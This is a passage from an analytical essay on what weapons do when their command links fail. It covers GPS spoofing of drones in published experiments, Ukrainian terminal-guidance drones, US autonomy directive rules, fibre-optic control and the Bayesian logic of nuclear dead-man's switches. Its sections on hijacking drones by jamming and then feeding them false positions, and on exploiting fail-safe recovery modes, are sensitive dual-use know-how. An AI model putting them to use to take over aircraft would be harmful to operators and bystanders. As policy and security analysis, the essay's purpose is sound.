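Six months later Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, and his students tried the second half of the Iranian story, GPS spoofing, on a civilian drone. The university's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) presents this as the first successful demonstration of its kind. The Department of Homeland Security had invited the team to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, on the condition that it bring its own target. The team brought a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone of a type that police forces used, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*.

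On 19 June 2012, an unmodified drone hovered about 60 feet above the desert, holding its position automatically, while a team transmitted false GPS signals from a hilltop 620 metres away (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, *Drone Hack*, 2012). These signals immediately took over the drone's GPS receiver, and the position it reported began to drift although the drone was still in place. The autopilot corrected for this apparent drift by flying the drone in the opposite direction.

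In the last three captures the team forced the drone sharply downwards. The drone had a separate altimeter, but its software also used vertical speed from the GPS receiver to estimate height, so the altimeter did not prevent the descent.

The team claimed only short-term control, and a safety pilot stood by to stop the aircraft from drifting away. The operator needed to know the aircraft's true position to within metres at every moment to steer it. It was fairly easy to make a drone crash but not to guide it precisely. The team never cut the control link or sent the drone home, so the test didn't show that anyone could make a returning aircraft land at a chosen place.

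The drone industry stressed these limits in a statement to a U.S. House hearing a month later. It argued that spoofing was feasible against a low, hovering aircraft with few safeguards but much harder in real conditions, and noted that the Texas software had taken four years to develop. Shepard and colleagues agreed that their equipment was beyond an ordinary hacker, but they estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build something similar within a year. Outside tests, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that spoofing interfered with the missions of U.S. Customs and Border Protection drones near the Mexican border.

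### How four consumer drones responded

Jamming a drone that carries a bomb may leave it hovering over its target. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019), a peer-reviewed study by researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, therefore examined whether false satellite signals could move such a drone away safely. The study assumed that a terrorist would use autopilot and need no control link, so it dealt with the safety mode that starts when satellite navigation fails.

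The team studied four models. It flew three of them outdoors with government permission, ten times each, and simulated the fourth. It then measured how far each drone's direction of travel differed from the intended one:

| Model | Response when satellite navigation fails | Response when a signal returns | Largest error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Stops and hovers | Uses the signal to hold position | About 19° |
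| DJI Phantom 4 | Stops and hovers | Uses the signal to hold position | Less than 3° |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Stops and hovers | Resumes its route | 10° |
| 3DR Solo (simulation only) | Stops and hovers | Stays in its safety mode | Less than 9° |

The recovery procedure in the first three models took any usable signal as a sign that the problem was over, without checking whether the signal was genuine. The designers had planned for tall buildings temporarily blocking satellite signals. An attacker could therefore use interference to push the drone into its safety mode, then control its movement with a false signal.

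The Solo, by contrast, ignored all satellite signals once its safety mode had started, so an attacker could steer it only without triggering that mode. This was possible in the simulation because the manufacturer had made the drone tolerate brief disagreements between its sensors. Without that tolerance, it would have stopped flying its route whenever reception was poor.

The directional results are impressive, but a small error in angle becomes a large error in position over a long flight. The Bebop trials also assumed that the hijacker already knew where the drone was going. In an earlier simulation, members of the Texas group had achieved only rough control (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*), and Noh and colleagues criticised the simulation for leaving out safety modes.

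Manufacturers can also change the software. In *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022), researchers sent false GPS signals to a newer DJI model, the Mavic 2 Pro, and it kept its original location as home. They inferred from this behaviour that DJI had fixed the weakness found in earlier studies.

### Jamming first, then false positions

The Iranian engineer described an attack in two steps. The attacker first forces the drone into its default behaviour, then manipulates the information that behaviour relies on. The first step requires no access to the control codes, because the drone's own software starts the flight home. In the second step, the software still steers correctly towards a stored point, but from a false position.

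Jamming the link also prevents the operator from noticing and correcting a navigation error. With a picture from the aircraft, he might see an unfamiliar valley and take over.

The evidence for the full sequence is weaker than the evidence for each step. If Iran's account of the RQ-170 is true, both steps were used against a military aircraft. The Texas team demonstrated only the second step. The KAIST field trials combined the two, but the researchers triggered the safety mode by disrupting satellite reception, not by jamming a control link.

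As the Solo shows, a default can resist the second step by ignoring information an attacker can falsify. But the attacker can still use the first step to stop the mission, and a drone that hovers until its battery runs down may be nearly as useful to him as one he can steer.

### Defences and their costs

Inertial navigation avoids outside signals. Sensors measure the aircraft's acceleration and rotation, and a computer works out how far it has moved from its last known position. The cost is an error that grows with time. If a sensor has a constant acceleration error *b*, the position error after time *t* is roughly

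error = ½ × *b* × *t*²

For example, an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared would put the aircraft 18 metres off after one minute and about 1.8 kilometres off after ten. Better sensors drift less, but they cost more and are often heavier. Noh and colleagues found that most consumer drones do not allow autopilot flight without satellite navigation, because their inertial sensors are too inaccurate.

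Even imprecise sensors can reveal a sudden jump in the GPS position, but a small shift is harder to catch. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that most defences ignore false shifts of up to about 10 metres, because ordinary GPS errors can be that large. Ignoring such shifts is often acceptable for one drone in open sky, but less so for a swarm flying close together. A stricter alarm would catch more attacks but also interrupt more flights that aren't under attack, especially in cities, where signals bounce off buildings.

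Authenticated signals let a receiver check that a message came from a satellite. According to the industry's statement to Congress, the Pentagon has required receivers with this protection in newly bought drones since October 2006. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* found that civilian operators still mostly lack it. The civilian schemes proposed in 2012 had no dedicated funding. They would also have left five minutes between checks on each satellite's signal, long enough for a drone flying at 15 metres per second to cover 4.5 kilometres.

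Authentication prevents an attacker from forging a navigation signal but not from jamming it. An aircraft that loses its protected signal therefore needs another default. If it falls back on the civilian signal, the attacker can forge that one, and if it doesn't, it may be unable to navigate home.

An operator could also vary the drone's return behaviour, such as its route, waiting time or landing place, from one flight to the next. Strategic Air Command similarly moved its bombers' "Fail Safe" point for every mission. Such changes make it harder for an enemy to wait along the route or prepare a false landing site. They help less against an attacker who already controls the aircraft's apparent position. In the DJI trials, the researchers did not need to know the planned route.

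Variety in lost-link procedures endangers other aircraft. Dillingham (2012), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, told Congress that the procedures already differed so much that controllers could not predict them. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* argued for a standard procedure. In a simulation study for the FAA, researchers recommended that controllers receive the details within two minutes and that the aircraft then make no turn for at least four minutes. A border patrol flying drones near an airport cannot ignore these concerns, although a military operator over enemy territory can. Operators could compromise by changing the procedure between flights and giving controllers each version in advance, but an enemy would then have more places to steal it from.

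Noh and colleagues suggested that a traffic-management system could track every drone and take control of any that left its registered path. This would catch many hijackings that the aircraft's own sensors miss. But taking control requires a working link, and in a two-step attack the enemy has already jammed it. The ground station could then detect that the drone was going to the wrong place but not stop it.

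## Jammed drones in Ukraine that finish the attack alone

Flying home when the link is lost is a sensible default for a surveillance drone, which can try again another day, but for a small attack drone it means the attack has failed. In Ukraine, both armies jam each other's radios, so a drone that breaks off whenever it loses contact with its operator is easy to stop. Designers on both sides have therefore worked on drones that can finish an attack without the link.

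### Why the link fails near the target

The operator of a small attack drone usually steers it by watching video from its camera. The control signal is weakest near the target, where the drone is farthest from its operator and closest to any jammer protecting the target. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so at the drone's receiver

jammer's signal ÷ operator's signal = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

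Suppose a jammer sits on the target vehicle, the operator is 8 kilometres from the drone, and both transmit with equal power. When the drone is 1 kilometre from the vehicle, the jammer's signal is 64 times as strong as the operator's. At 100 metres it is 6,400 times as strong. Better antennas and frequency changes help the operator, but the jammer is still closer to the drone.

The most widely repeated hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* quotes her March 2025 estimate that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. In her CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, she writes that it makes strikes three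 to four times more likely to succeed. That matches a starting rate of 20 percent, but a rise from 10 percent would be seven- or eightfold.

At least eight in ten manually flown drones missed, but Bondar blames poor operator skills as well as electronic warfare, so these numbers don't show how many drones jamming defeats. The estimates are also old for a war in which technology changes quickly. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team that found its carefully tuned device obsolete within three months.

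According to Breaking Defense (2025), Bondar estimated that about 0.5 percent of the drones Ukraine was buying, or some 10,000, had such guidance, though she cautioned that the true number might be much higher. She thought the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have it. Breaking Defense called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which is too high unless Ukraine also bought far more drones. If the number of drones stayed the same, and half hit 75 percent of the time and the rest 15 percent, the average hit rate would be 45 percent, three times the old rate.

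### From a marked target to a hit

Terminal guidance means the weapon steers itself during the last part of its flight, which Euromaidan Press puts at 100 to 1,000 metres for these drones. In a typical attack, the operator flies the drone towards the enemy, finds a vehicle in the video and marks it on the screen. The drone's software stores what the marked patch looks like. It then searches each new frame for the best match, measures how far the match has moved from the centre, and steers to bring it back.

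If a jammer cuts the link after the operator has marked a vehicle, the drone needs no outside signal to keep tracking the vehicle and fly into it. The operator's screen goes blank, and he may never learn whether the drone hit.

The software can also lose its target, for instance if the vehicle drives behind trees or into smoke. Designers need another default for this case. The drone could fly on to the last known position, crash in an empty field or search for the vehicle again. Searching is the riskiest choice, because the drone may find a similar vehicle that nobody selected.

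A drone with terminal guidance starts its attack on a valid order from its operator rather than in response to lost contact, but losing contact no longer stops it. In this respect it resembles a bomber whose crew has orders to continue unless recalled, a rule that Strategic Air Command avoided.

The Estonian team's newer product uses the drone's camera and a neural network to navigate when jamming has blocked both radio and satellite positioning. This can get a drone to the right area, but a person or a system still has to pick the target there.

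### When software picks the target

A more autonomous drone could lose contact with its operator before he has marked a target, fly on to a set area and attack whatever its software recognises as a tank. This would be a default-to-launch rule. The condition for attacking would be a match between the camera picture and a stored class of targets, and an enemy could produce that match with a convincing dummy.

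There is little public evidence that either army has used drones in this way. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, June 2025), an Institute for the Study of War report, described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop and deploy drones with artificial intelligence. The hit rates Bondar reports are not evidence of such use, because terminal guidance can produce them even when a person chooses every target.

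Isolated cases could easily have escaped notice. Wreckage beside a burnt tank does not show whether a person or a program picked the tank, and an operator who had already lost the video may not know either. The technology has also had a year and a half to develop since Stepanenko's report.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. But the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised two months earlier, said future warfare might require completely autonomous systems.

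### The American rule for lost communications

US Directive 3000.09 distinguishes between these two kinds of drone, but it does not bind Ukraine or Russia. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons.

The original version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had an explicit rule on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons carried on uncrewed vehicles. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets an operator has selected. During "degraded or lost communications", such a weapon must not select and engage new targets by itself, but it could still finish an attack on a target that an authorised operator had already chosen.

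The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current text that can be confirmed, no longer contains that sentence, but other clauses have much the same effect. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows terminal guidance if the operator still decides which targets to attack. A weapon with any autonomous mode generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive it. A drone that starts picking targets when it loses its link has such a mode, even if an operator controls it on most flights.

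The directive also defines a "specific target group" narrowly. A particular formation of tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. This helps to classify what a drone does after its link fails:

| What the drone does without its operator | Who chose the target | How the 2023 directive applies |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps tracking the vehicle he marked | The operator | Semi-autonomous, with no special senior review |
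| Loses that vehicle and searches for it again | The operator, if the software finds the right one | Semi-autonomous if the design is meant to attack only that vehicle |
| Attacks another vehicle of the same model instead | The software | Autonomous if designed to do this, so senior review applies; otherwise a failure |
| Attacks the first tank it recognises in a set area | The software | Autonomous, so senior review applies |

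Another clause requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from its operator. A drone that has lost contact cannot get that input, so it has to break off once it exceeds those limits.

Drones that select their own targets can be approved through senior review, which the deputy secretary of defense can waive in cases of urgent military need. The directive's 2012 version also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside its ordinary rules. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses that the directive has never required a "human in the loop", although American officials and foreign leaders often cite it as if it did.

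The directive's wording may have changed again. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. In mid-August, the Department of War (formerly Defense) still showed the January 2023 version in *DoW Issuances*, its official list of directives. It is unclear whether a new version followed. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December about plans to put the military's drone efforts under one headquarters but did not mention a revised directive, which is only weak evidence that none had appeared.

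Jamming exposes a conflict in Trump's memorandum. The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. It also requires such systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". If a drone stops when jammed, the adversary has prevented its use, but if it carries on, nobody can monitor or correct it. The revised targeting doctrine has a similar problem, because it foresees AI starting actions "with human monitoring", and monitoring a distant weapon requires a working link.

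### Decoys and hidden targets

A defender who can no longer stop a drone by jamming can try to deceive its camera. If the drone uses terminal guidance, a decoy has to fool the operator before he marks it as the target. Once he has marked a real vehicle, the defender can try to make the drone lose track of it by using smoke or driving it under cover. If the drone picks its own targets, a decoy has to fool only the software, and jamming helps by keeping the operator from seeing the mistake.

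Deceiving these drones may be harder than it sounds, because Bondar's study found that recognition software can counter decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. It also found that the range at which drones recognise targets had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. But according to the study, the software needs a constant supply of new battlefield data because the enemy keeps changing its methods.

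Drones running the same software can also all fail in the same way. If one misjudges whether a shape under a net is a tank, a thousand others are likely to make the same mistake, where human operators may disagree. This will continue until someone notices and sends an update, which will take longer if the operators have lost their video.

Hiding is more useful against a drone that has lost its operator. If a truck disappears into a barn, a simple tracking program may have nothing to follow, while an operator can guess where it went and wait for it to come out. Physical barriers work whether or not the drone has a link. Ukraine's forces hang nets to catch Russian drones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*.

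A cynical enemy could place a dummy gun beside a hospital, jam the operator and let the software attack it, losing only the dummy while getting pictures of an atrocity. This is hypothetical, and the trick could also fool a human operator, but an operator with working video might notice the hospital. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, has said he can foresee AI determining which targets to hit. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people must first be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

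### A truck whose soldiers surrender

Terminal guidance can also turn a lawful attack into an unlawful result without any deception. Suppose an operator marks a truck full of enemy soldiers from 1,000 metres away, and the drone flies towards it at 20 metres per second:

| Time after marking | Distance left | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1,000 metres | The operator marks the truck, which is a lawful target |
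| 10 seconds | 800 metres | A jammer cuts the link, and the drone continues |
| 25 seconds | 500 metres | The truck stops, and the soldiers throw out their rifles and raise their hands |
| 50 seconds | 0 metres | The drone hits the truck |

The law of war forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered. With a working link, the operator would have had 25 seconds to see the raised hands and turn the drone away. The drone's camera may have filmed the surrender, but its software was only tracking the shape of a truck. The operator's decision was reasonable, and the software worked as he had instructed.

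The same timing could lead to friendly fire instead of an unlawful killing of prisoners. If the operator's own infantry captured the truck at 25 seconds, the drone would hit them.

A drone that broke off its attack on losing its link would have spared everyone in the truck, but it would also have spared soldiers who had no intention of surrendering whenever their jammer worked. An operator could instead wait until the drone is 200 metres away to mark the truck, leaving only 10 seconds in which he might be unable to call off the attack. But at that distance a jammer on the truck would have an advantage of 1,600 to one in the earlier example, so the link might fail before he could mark the truck.

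The danger grows with the time a drone spends out of contact. Suppose, for illustration, that each minute there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of something happening that would make the operator call off the attack. Over the 40 seconds between losing the link and hitting the target, the chance is about 0.07 percent. For a drone that searches for its own target for 20 minutes, it is about 2 percent. A ceasefire could begin in those 20 minutes, and the drone would not receive the order to stop, just as a cut-off Iranian unit might not.

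In 2023 the Pentagon removed several references to "control" from the directive but kept the requirement for appropriate human judgement. An official said the change was for technical accuracy, but Human Rights Watch criticised it, replying that control includes both the mental judgement and the physical act of preventing harm. The difference matters in the case of the truck, because the operator exercised his judgement when he marked it but had no control ten seconds later.

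### Control through a glass fibre

Both armies also counter jamming with fibre-optic drones, which keep the operator in control. Each drone unwinds a spool of glass fibre as it flies. The fibre carries video to the operator and commands to the drone, so there is no control signal for a radio jammer to block. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes a Ukrainian workshop building and repairing these drones in November 2025, and notes that they are also harder to detect because they do not rely on radio. Meduza's *How drones change everything and nothing* (2025) names a phase of the drone war after the technology.

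In the truck example, an operator with an intact fibre would see the surrender and could steer away. Fibre therefore protects against jamming while still letting the operator call off an attack. The American directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand through a wire, so a one-way attack drone flown by fibre all the way to its target would probably be excluded.

A drone controlled through optical fibre cannot fly farther than its spool allows, and a longer spool takes up weight that could otherwise go to explosives or batteries. The fibre can snag on trees or break in a sharp turn, and the enemy may be able to follow it back towards the operator.

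A broken fibre cuts the drone off from its operator just as jamming a radio link does, so designers still have to decide whether the drone should then stop or continue its attack. They could add terminal guidance as a backup, but then the operator could not call off an attack if the fibre broke after he had marked a target. The fibre also doesn't protect the operator. If an enemy shell kills him, the drone gets no further commands even if the link still works.

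## Which default gives an attacker more

Whether the link is a glass fibre or a naval broadcast, somebody has to decide in advance what a weapon should do when it fails. The nine cases differ in what they decided, and so in what an attacker would have to do:

| Case | Default | Gates | Who decides | Time available | What an attacker must do | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bombers, 1961 | Hold | A valid "go" order | The president | At least two hours | Block the order, or forge it | Bombers turn back during a real attack |
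| American forces today | Hold | A valid order with unlock codes | The president or a lawful successor | About six minutes for silo missiles, months for submarines | Cut off everyone who can give the order, or every channel that carries it | No retaliation |
| Perimeter | Launch | Preliminary command, silence from two authorities, nuclear explosions | Officers in a reserve post | As long as they dare to wait | Get the leaders to send the command, then supply silence and explosions | Nuclear war while the leaders are alive |
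| B-59, 1962 | Hold, unless the hull is holed | An officer with the keys | The captain and at least one other officer | Four hours, then seconds | Keep the boat down and frighten its crew | A nuclear torpedo starts a war |
| British submarines | Secret | Signs of attack and no orders | The prime minister by letter, or the commander | Reportedly several days | Silence many broadcasts and fake an attack | A strike on the wrong country, or none on the right one |
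| North Korea | Launch, on paper | An attack that endangers the command system | Kim, or officers under his secret plan | None, if "immediately" is meant | Hit a shared link, perhaps by mistake | A nuclear answer to a conventional strike |
| Iran, 2026 | Launch, by Araghchi's account | A war that units can see for themselves | Local commanders | Hours | Kill the leaders | Strikes on neutral countries and a ceasefire that some units miss |
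| Drones that fly home | Hold | Often a countdown | Makers and operators, before take-off | Seconds to minutes | Jam the link, then falsify the position | The enemy captures the aircraft |
| Ukrainian and Russian drones with terminal guidance | Finish the attack | A target that the operator has marked | The operator, before the link fails | Under a minute | Hide the target, or deceive the operator before he marks it | The drone hits soldiers who have surrendered |

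Silence alone does not fire a weapon in any of the nuclear cases. To set off a force that can fire without orders, an attacker usually has to silence its command links and also imitate something else, such as a nuclear explosion. This protects the force only to the extent that one attacker would find it hard to do both.

### How much silence should change a commander's mind

A commander loses contact with his headquarters during a tense week. (All the numbers that follow are illustrative, here and in the rest of the section.) Before the link failed, he put the chance that a nuclear attack had begun at 0.001, or one in a thousand. An attack would silence his link with probability 0.9. Without an attack, a fault or a jammer would silence it with probability 0.01. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the attack is real is the probability of an attack with silence, divided by the probability of silence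 from any cause:

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

Silence therefore raises the chance of an attack from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent. About eleven in twelve such silences would still be harmless, because attacks are rare.

Now add a sensor that reports nuclear explosions with probability 0.95 in a real attack and 0.0001 otherwise. If its errors have nothing to do with failures of the link, the probabilities multiply:

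(0.001 × 0.9 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999

The commander can now be more than 99 percent sure. His confidence comes from multiplying 0.01 by 0.0001, which puts the chance of two false signals coinciding at one in a million.

An adversary who can produce both signals does not need a coincidence. If there is a chance of 0.001 that somebody has done so, false silence with a false explosion becomes about a thousand times more likely than before:

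(0.001 × 0.9 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.46

The commander's confidence has fallen from 99.9 percent to 46 percent. Even a sensor that never missed an explosion and never erred on its own would raise it to only about 47 percent, because the remaining doubt comes from the adversary. The 1965 power cut produced both kinds of false signal without an adversary.

### When a strike costs less than waiting

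How sure should the commander be before he acts? Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, C_F the cost of a false trigger and C_M the cost of paralysis. If he strikes, he is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so his expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F. If he holds, it is *p* × C_M. Striking is the cheaper choice when

*p* × C_M > (1 − *p*) × C_F

which rearranges to

*p* > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, so he should hold at 46 percent and strike at 99.9 percent. If a false trigger is nine times as bad as paralysis, the threshold rises to 90 percent. At the 8 percent that silence alone gives, a strike makes sense only if paralysis is more than eleven times as bad as a false trigger. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting another hour, which is often the best choice.

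C_M should include only what the commander's strike would change. It should leave out the destruction of the country if the warheads have already landed, because the country has suffered that loss whatever he does. A strike might destroy weapons that the enemy has not yet fired, protect an ally who would be next, or give the survivors a better position in ending the war. Some people would also value punishment for its own sake. But the strike would kill a great many people who had no part in the attack, and might provoke another attack on the survivors.

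For a submarine commander who believes his country has been destroyed, C_M could be close to zero. The threshold is then close to 100 percent, and he has little reason to fire even if he is certain. Denis Healey thought he would have decided against retaliation, which fits this reasoning.

The main benefit of a promise to retaliate is that it may prevent an attack, so this benefit should count when a government chooses a rule in peacetime, not when it decides whether to fire. If a default-to-launch rule cut the yearly chance of a nuclear attack from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent, and a false trigger did as much harm as being attacked (because the victim would strike back), the rule would be worth having only if it misfired less than once in 2,000 years on average. Nobody can test a nuclear command system for long enough to confirm such a low rate.

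A government can therefore want its enemies to expect retaliation and still have little reason to retaliate once it has been attacked. An enemy who sees this may doubt the threat, and handing the decision to a computer is one way to remove that doubt.

### An experiment on automated threats

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tests whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable and more effective. It compares a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

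Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version people decide whether to launch, and in the other Russian artificial intelligence systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

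| Participants | Versions each person read | Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat | Fear of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | One | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower: 20 percent strongly opposed defying an automated threat, against 10.9 percent for the other kind | More than 13 points higher |
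| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | One, with milder wording | Higher | Lower, but not by a statistically significant amount | Higher |
| 117 British members of parliament, October 2024 | Both, in random order | About 39 percent in both versions | Support for defiance about nine points lower | No significant difference |

The milder wording dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz had worried that this sentence exaggerated the contrast.

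Automation made the members of parliament more willing to back down, but it didn't make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for this puzzling result. The members may have felt less sure of their own estimate when nobody could bargain with the machine, or they may have thought such an unprecedented threat would make a retreat easier to justify to voters. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a shorter account for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down". That summary leaves out that the members, the group closest to real decisions, didn't think a strike was more likely.

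The study supports the claim that automation can strengthen a threat somewhat, but 42 to 47 percent of the first public sample still supported defying Putin. Real governments would seldom have firm confirmation that such a system was switched on, and survey respondents risk nothing by choosing defiance. The imagined system also reacts to NATO's weapons rather than to lost contact, so the experiment tests whether giving up control over the response strengthens threats in general, not whether a dead man's switch deters an attack on a country's leaders.

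A state that automated its weapons for this kind of leverage would be easier to exploit. The system in the scenario has a single condition, a detection by early warning, which false data could meet. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call automation extremely dangerous and do not recommend it.

### Who gains from a false trigger

An enemy who sets off another country's nuclear weapons will usually be their target, which is a default-to-launch system's best protection against a deliberate attack by the state it is aimed at. Lindsay lists as exceptions hackers who get into an automatic deterrent and want the apocalypse, cause it by mistake, or are skilled enough to set off just enough bombs to ruin the enemy and spare themselves. The last would take extraordinary intelligence and luck. A mistake is much easier to imagine, since an intruder who is only looking around may not know which part of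 the system he has disturbed.

A false trigger makes more sense for an attacker who will not be hit. In *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, Futter (2016) expects states mostly to try to disable nuclear weapons, and non-state groups to try to cause their use. He adds that protecting against one threat can weaken protection against the other. He judges that the United States and Russia, and to a lesser extent China, have prioritized making sure their weapons will fire when ordered, which leaves more openings for outsiders who want a launch.

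Insiders have an advantage over outsiders because they may already hold codes or know which evidence the system accepts. Threats of punishment can't prevent accidents, because nobody intends them.

An enemy trying to cause paralysis can also accidentally cause a false trigger, for instance by jamming Russian command links without knowing that the leaders have already sent Perimeter's preliminary command.

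A catalytic nuclear war is a war between two nuclear powers that a third party provokes. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would provoke one between the United States and the Soviet Union. It never happened, and many thought the idea unworkable. Johnson argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that digital technology has made such a war more plausible, because a third party no longer needs nuclear weapons to provoke it.

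His summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, opens with a real incident. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter with a thinly veiled nuclear threat. The article then describes fictional cases. In one, hackers feed a state's intelligence system a fake video of a rival's generals planning a first strike. In another, a group attacks two states at once and makes each believe the other is responsible.

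In the 2016 hoax, a minister reacted quickly to a false report, but he did so with a tweet, and Israel denied the story. Johnson's scenarios all require a leader to believe the deception and decide to strike, and he accepts that diplomacy or quick exposure of the fake could prevent the strike. A default-to-launch rule removes some of these chances to stop it, because the leaders are already out of contact when the rule applies. But a fake video cannot cut a cable or set off a detonation sensor, so the most a third party could do with one against Perimeter is help bring about the preliminary command.

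### Cutting every channel

Paralysis offers a deliberate first striker something much more valuable, which is the chance to attack and not be hit back. But he has to cut every channel. If he has a 0.9 chance of cutting each one, and the channels are independent, his chance of cutting them all is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 for five channels

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 for ten

With ten channels, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of cutting each one would still face a 65 percent chance that an order gets through. To be 95 percent sure of cutting all ten, he would need a success rate of about 99.5 percent on each.

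The channels have to be independent, though. If all ten run through one relay station, as SAC's warning lines did in 1961, the attacker needs to succeed only once, and his chance returns to 90 percent. The Arms Control Association lists ground, airborne, maritime, space and cyber systems in the American network, but these overlap. For example, an aircraft's crew may depend on a ground station to learn that there is an order to relay.

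James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) that once older systems had gone, the United States would rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces. A handful of ground stations and aircraft would serve as backup. To retaliate after an attack, a country must be able to communicate with its surviving missiles and submarines. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that weaknesses in command and control undermine an assumption in much writing on nuclear strategy, that a secure second strike, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate, is easy to obtain.

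A first striker also has trouble knowing whether his plan would work. He can test a bomb on a range, but Lindsay points out that almost every cyber operation needs custom engineering for its target. Such operations also require secrecy, which is dangerous in a crisis. The attacker may push harder because he believes he has disabled the other side's weapons, while the victim stands firm because he believes they work. This can lead to a war that neither would have chosen if both had had the same information.

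### Conventional attacks on nuclear links

Many command systems carry both nuclear and conventional orders, so an enemy can cut off communication with nuclear forces without meaning to. One side might destroy a satellite or transmitter to gain an advantage in a conventional war and also damage the other's nuclear command system. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these "incidental attacks". He sees the danger growing because non-nuclear weapons can now reach more of these targets, the nuclear system depends increasingly on shared equipment, the United States has cut its backups to save money, and American, Russian and Chinese war plans all foresee attacks on command systems.

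Early-warning satellites are his clearest example. American ones detect nuclear missiles, but they also help trigger defences against conventional missiles. If those defences were working well in a war in Europe or Asia, Russia or China would have a reason to blind the satellites. The United States could be similarly tempted if it deploys long-range gliding missiles with conventional warheads. These missiles fly too low for most warning radars to detect, so Russia's early-warning satellites would become part of its conventional defence and worth attacking.

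Such a war changes what silence means. In peacetime, by the earlier figures, the commander's link fails without a nuclear attack with probability 0.01. In a conventional war in which both sides bomb and jam shared links, that figure might be 0.5. A nuclear attack would also be more likely to begin with, say 5 percent instead of 0.1. When his link goes dead, the chance that a nuclear attack is under way is

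(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percent. But an officer who still thought of a dead link as a rare event would use 0.01 in place of 0.5, and would arrive at 83 percent. He would be making an honest mistake with correct equipment.

Acton's first remedy is for defence establishments to recognise that an attack on a shared system may have a conventional purpose, and to plan their own attacks knowing that the other side may misread them. He would put a senior official in charge of this.

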